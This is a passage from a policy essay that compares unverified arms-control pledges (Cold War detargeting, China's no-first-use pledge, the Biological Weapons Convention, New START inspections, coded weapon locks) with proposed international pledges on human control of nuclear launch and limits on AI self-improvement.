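According to Blair, Russia put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memories. A single order over a computer network could re-aim all the silo-based missiles within ten seconds. There was no provision for verification, so Blair relied on research rather than inspection.

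The two countries' versions of the promise would also have worked differently in an accident. Blair testified that an American missile launched by mistake would fall in the ocean, while a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, perhaps Chicago. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* was more hopeful and said the agreement made accidental war less likely. If Blair was right about the Russian missiles, almost all of the reduction in risk came from the change to American missiles.

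Critics quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997) said that the agreement had no practical military significance. Yeltsin had announced that year that Russia would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but aides quickly explained that only the targeting would change. An inspector could have confirmed the removal of a warhead, but not a change to targeting data in a computer.

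### No first use

China declared after its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Inspections cannot verify a promise about a future decision, so outsiders study China's forces instead. For decades China had a small arsenal and apparently stored most warheads away from their missiles, which is consistent with a plan only to retaliate. That evidence has weakened as the arsenal has grown, to more than 600 warheads according to Croucher.

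For 62 years China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but no other country has used one in that time either, including those that refuse to make such a promise. The record therefore can't show how much the promise restrains China. The effect of a pledge of human control over launch would be hard to judge for the same reason, because decades without a nuclear launch would be likely with or without it.

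Greater reliance on early warning also means China could break the promise by mistake. If it launched because of a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons even though its leaders believed they were retaliating.

China proposed in July 2024 that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agree not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Tong Zhao argues that other governments should question Beijing about the idea rather than dismiss it. They could ask, for example, whether a demonstration explosion in a crisis would count as use. The answers would at least make it harder to claim later that the promise meant something else.

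The Soviet Union made its own no-first-use pledge in 1982. According to Blair, a draft Russian doctrine abandoned it in 1992, and the official doctrine confirmed this in November 1993. Russia dropped the pledge because its conventional army had fallen apart by then and its planners wanted nuclear weapons to make up for the weakness.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American trials had suggested that the weapons could work on a large scale, but Nixon's science advisers considered them slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. From July 1971, the United States openly destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities, and it invited the Soviet health minister to see one of them.

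The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1971, and it opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, making and keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Parties can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but the convention does not provide for inspections.

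Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer but secretly worked on germ weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials asked about it, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

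The two superpowers had judged the same weapons very differently. Fear of American cheating may help explain the Soviet decision. A Russian specialist quoted by Bidgood and Revill said the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances, whatever proof the United States offered. Showing a few converted buildings couldn't rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere.

The Biological Weapons Convention achieved something, since the United States gave up its biological weapons and no government now claims a right to have them. But when states tried to add inspections, the talks lasted more than six years and collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Adding verification to a ban is very hard once states have accepted the ban without it.

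### What inspectors counted

Missile treaties had the advantage of covering large, expensive objects that inspectors could count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. American inspectors also lived outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could check rail cars big enough to hold a banned missile. START I, signed in 1991, generally counted each missile of a given type as carrying an agreed number of warheads, so inspectors could calculate the total number of warheads from the number of missiles.

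New START, which took effect in 2011, came closer to counting the warheads themselves. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, to 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed, and to the 1,550 deployed warheads mentioned earlier. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains the main methods:

- Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk.
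- Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.
- During those ten visits, inspectors chose one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it. Each re-entry vehicle holds one warhead, and the host could put covers over them as long as the number remained clear.
- Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage.

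Checking ten missiles a year could deter large violations. If the host had put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random checks would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If it had done so on only 2% of them, the chance would be about 18%.

Russia stopped admitting inspectors in 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) still found, with high confidence, that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but added that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement came from satellites and other national intelligence methods. States can therefore partly check a limit on countable objects even after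 inspections end.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, and Russia says it will respect them as long as the United States does. Six months later, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said that Washington had refused to discuss the limits. The end of the treaty also closed its consultative commission, which NTI calls an established channel for dialogue.

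Software has no unit that inspectors can usefully count, as they can count warheads. Each additional warhead takes time, material and a factory to build, and can add to the damage done. A computer can copy a launch program in seconds, but ten copies are no more dangerous than one, and changing a single line of code can matter more than adding a thousand programs. Inspectors can count the chips used for AI research, but they cannot measure how much of that research humans do.

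Negotiators sometimes had to invent a way to measure compliance before a limit was useful. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty not to test nuclear devices above 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure underground explosions. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Governments could similarly run the same capability tests on the same AI models before negotiating a limit.

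### Coded locks and the two-person rule

Some of the most important nuclear safeguards began without a treaty. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with only one American guard to stop an unauthorised take-off. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for weapons in Europe. Without the code, a person who stole or seized a locked weapon couldn't set it off as designed.

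The two-person rule requires two authorised people for any critical task. In American missile bunkers, for example, the launch switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both at once. Like an approval step in software, the rule protects against misuse only if each person would refuse an improper order.

The United States tried to spread the idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons by example. A Pentagon official described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that Moscow would hear. Any effect was slow. Blair testified that Soviet tactical weapons built before the early 1980s had no such locks, and Britain, America's closest nuclear partner, still had bombs in the 1990s that crews armed with a simple key, like one for a bicycle lock.

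Sharing nuclear weapon locks was harder, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping other countries to make nuclear weapons, and a lock's design can reveal something about the weapon around it. In the 1970s, American scientists reportedly got around this by telling French engineers whether they were on the right track. Pakistan accepted American help with nuclear security after 2001 but reportedly refused American locks for fear of a hidden switch that could disable its weapons.

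Governments therefore seem to have adopted locks more because of example and self-interest than because of shared hardware. A lock protects a leader's authority from thieves and disobedient officers, so each government had a reason to adopt one even if its rivals didn't. Safeguards that keep a machine from launching nuclear weapons could spread for the same reason. AI laboratories have a weaker incentive to adopt human review, because it protects a company from its own models but also slows the company down.

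### When unchecked pledges held

The table lists four conditions that might help a pledge survive without full verification. "Reversal" means how quickly one side could undo its own restraint if it suspected the other of cheating.

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Gain from secret cheating | Reversal | Channel for questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and 1971 agreement | Very low | Almost none | Immediate | The hotline | Lasted |
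| 1991 reductions | Low, with savings | Small | Days for bombers, longer for dismantled weapons | Close contact between leaders | Largely kept, with disputes |
| 1994 targeting agreements | Almost none | A few seconds | Seconds | Hotline and regular talks | Apparently kept, but unconfirmed |
| China's no-first-use pledge | Low so far | Possibly large in a war | Not applicable, as others promised little in return | Occasional talks | Not broken |
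| Biological Weapons Convention | Low for Washington, high for Moscow | Large in Soviet eyes | Years | Consultations that produced false answers | Broken by the Soviet Union |

Five cases can't establish a law, but they best fit the view that governments keep pledges when doing so requires little sacrifice and breaking them would gain little. The Soviet no-first-use pledge supports this view, since it ended soon after keeping it began to require a greater sacrifice. A channel for governments to question each other helps honest ones clear up mistakes, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from lying about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

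Easy reversal also makes a promise easier for a government to accept, because the government can respond quickly if others cheat. However, Bidgood and Revill advise states that want others to follow them to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because such steps show that they are serious. The 1994 agreements showed little seriousness, which is partly why they were easy to accept.

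Countries may also keep a pledge because everyone would notice a breach. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have no outside verification, but they hardly need it because an attack would be obvious. By contrast, the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for years.

### The launch pledge and the 1994 agreements

A narrow pledge that no machine will make the final launch decision resembles the 1994 agreements in most respects. It requires little of leaders, who would gain almost nothing by cheating. It also depends on software that a state could change within seconds, and rivals can't observe compliance. Washington and Moscow still have their hotline, but the three powers have set no date for the dialogue on nuclear risks they promised in Shenzhen.

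The Russian zero flight plan is a warning for anyone drafting such a pledge, because both sides could claim to have kept a promise they had carried out very differently. A pledge of human control could hide a similar difference, so it should specify that a system must not launch if no officer answers.

The strongest objection to this comparison is that breaking the 1994 agreements would have made almost no difference. Russia would have saved only about ten seconds in a launch by secretly keeping its missiles aimed at American cities, whereas any false alarm could start a nuclear war if a state secretly let software launch its missiles. The survival of the 1994 agreements is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a more important promise.

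The greater danger is a good reason to ask for more than the 1994 agreements contained, such as the duty to report incidents that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1971. But it doesn't necessarily make cheating more attractive, because the cheating state would be among the first to suffer if its own system made a mistake. The comparison with earlier pledges fails if a leader fears a surprise attack so much that the risk seems worth taking.

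It also does not fit the wider promises well. A state that agreed to keep every action informing a launch decision under human control might have to sacrifice faster or more accurate warning. If its forces weakened, as Russia's did in the 1990s, it might drop that promise while keeping the one about the final decision.

### The self-improvement limit and the Biological Weapons Convention

A limit on self-improvement meets fewer of the conditions, since states would give up a lot by keeping it, and one that secretly broke it could gain a great deal. AI development also hasn't levelled off, and Bidgood and Revill's cases suggest that restraint is harder to achieve before a technology does.

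If one state had broken a pledge not to aim its missiles at another, the other could have caught up in ten seconds by retargeting its own. A laboratory could abandon a limit on AI self-improvement overnight, but it couldn't undo a rival's lead so quickly. Suppose two laboratories start level and one secretly doubles its pace for a year. It ends the year with two years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the laboratory that kept to the limit has one. If that laboratory then doubles its own pace, the gap stays the same size.

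AI research, like biology, uses equipment that can serve different purposes. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a data centre can serve customers or run automated research. In another annex to the Bidgood and Revill study, Christopher Park suggests that states could reassure each other about biological weapons by describing their military training and their oversight of defensive research, without revealing the research itself. AI laboratories could also describe their oversight, but describing training would be less useful for AI, because large-scale biological warfare needs many trained soldiers, while automated research needs fewer people the more successful it is.

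The best objection to the comparison is that AI companies would find it much harder to hide their work than Biopreparat did. They sell their models, so customers would notice a sudden jump in ability. Their employees change jobs and sometimes resign in public, and their largest data centres are visible in satellite images. Biopreparat never had to sell its weapons, and the Soviet state could stop its scientists from leaving.

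This objection is fairly strong for companies that need customers, and it suggests that a large violation might come to light within months rather than decades. It is weaker for a government laboratory that keeps its best models secret, or for a company that uses them only for its own research. Even then, intelligence agencies might notice a huge undeclared project, much as American agencies kept watching Russian missiles after inspections stopped, but they would struggle to tell who was doing the research.
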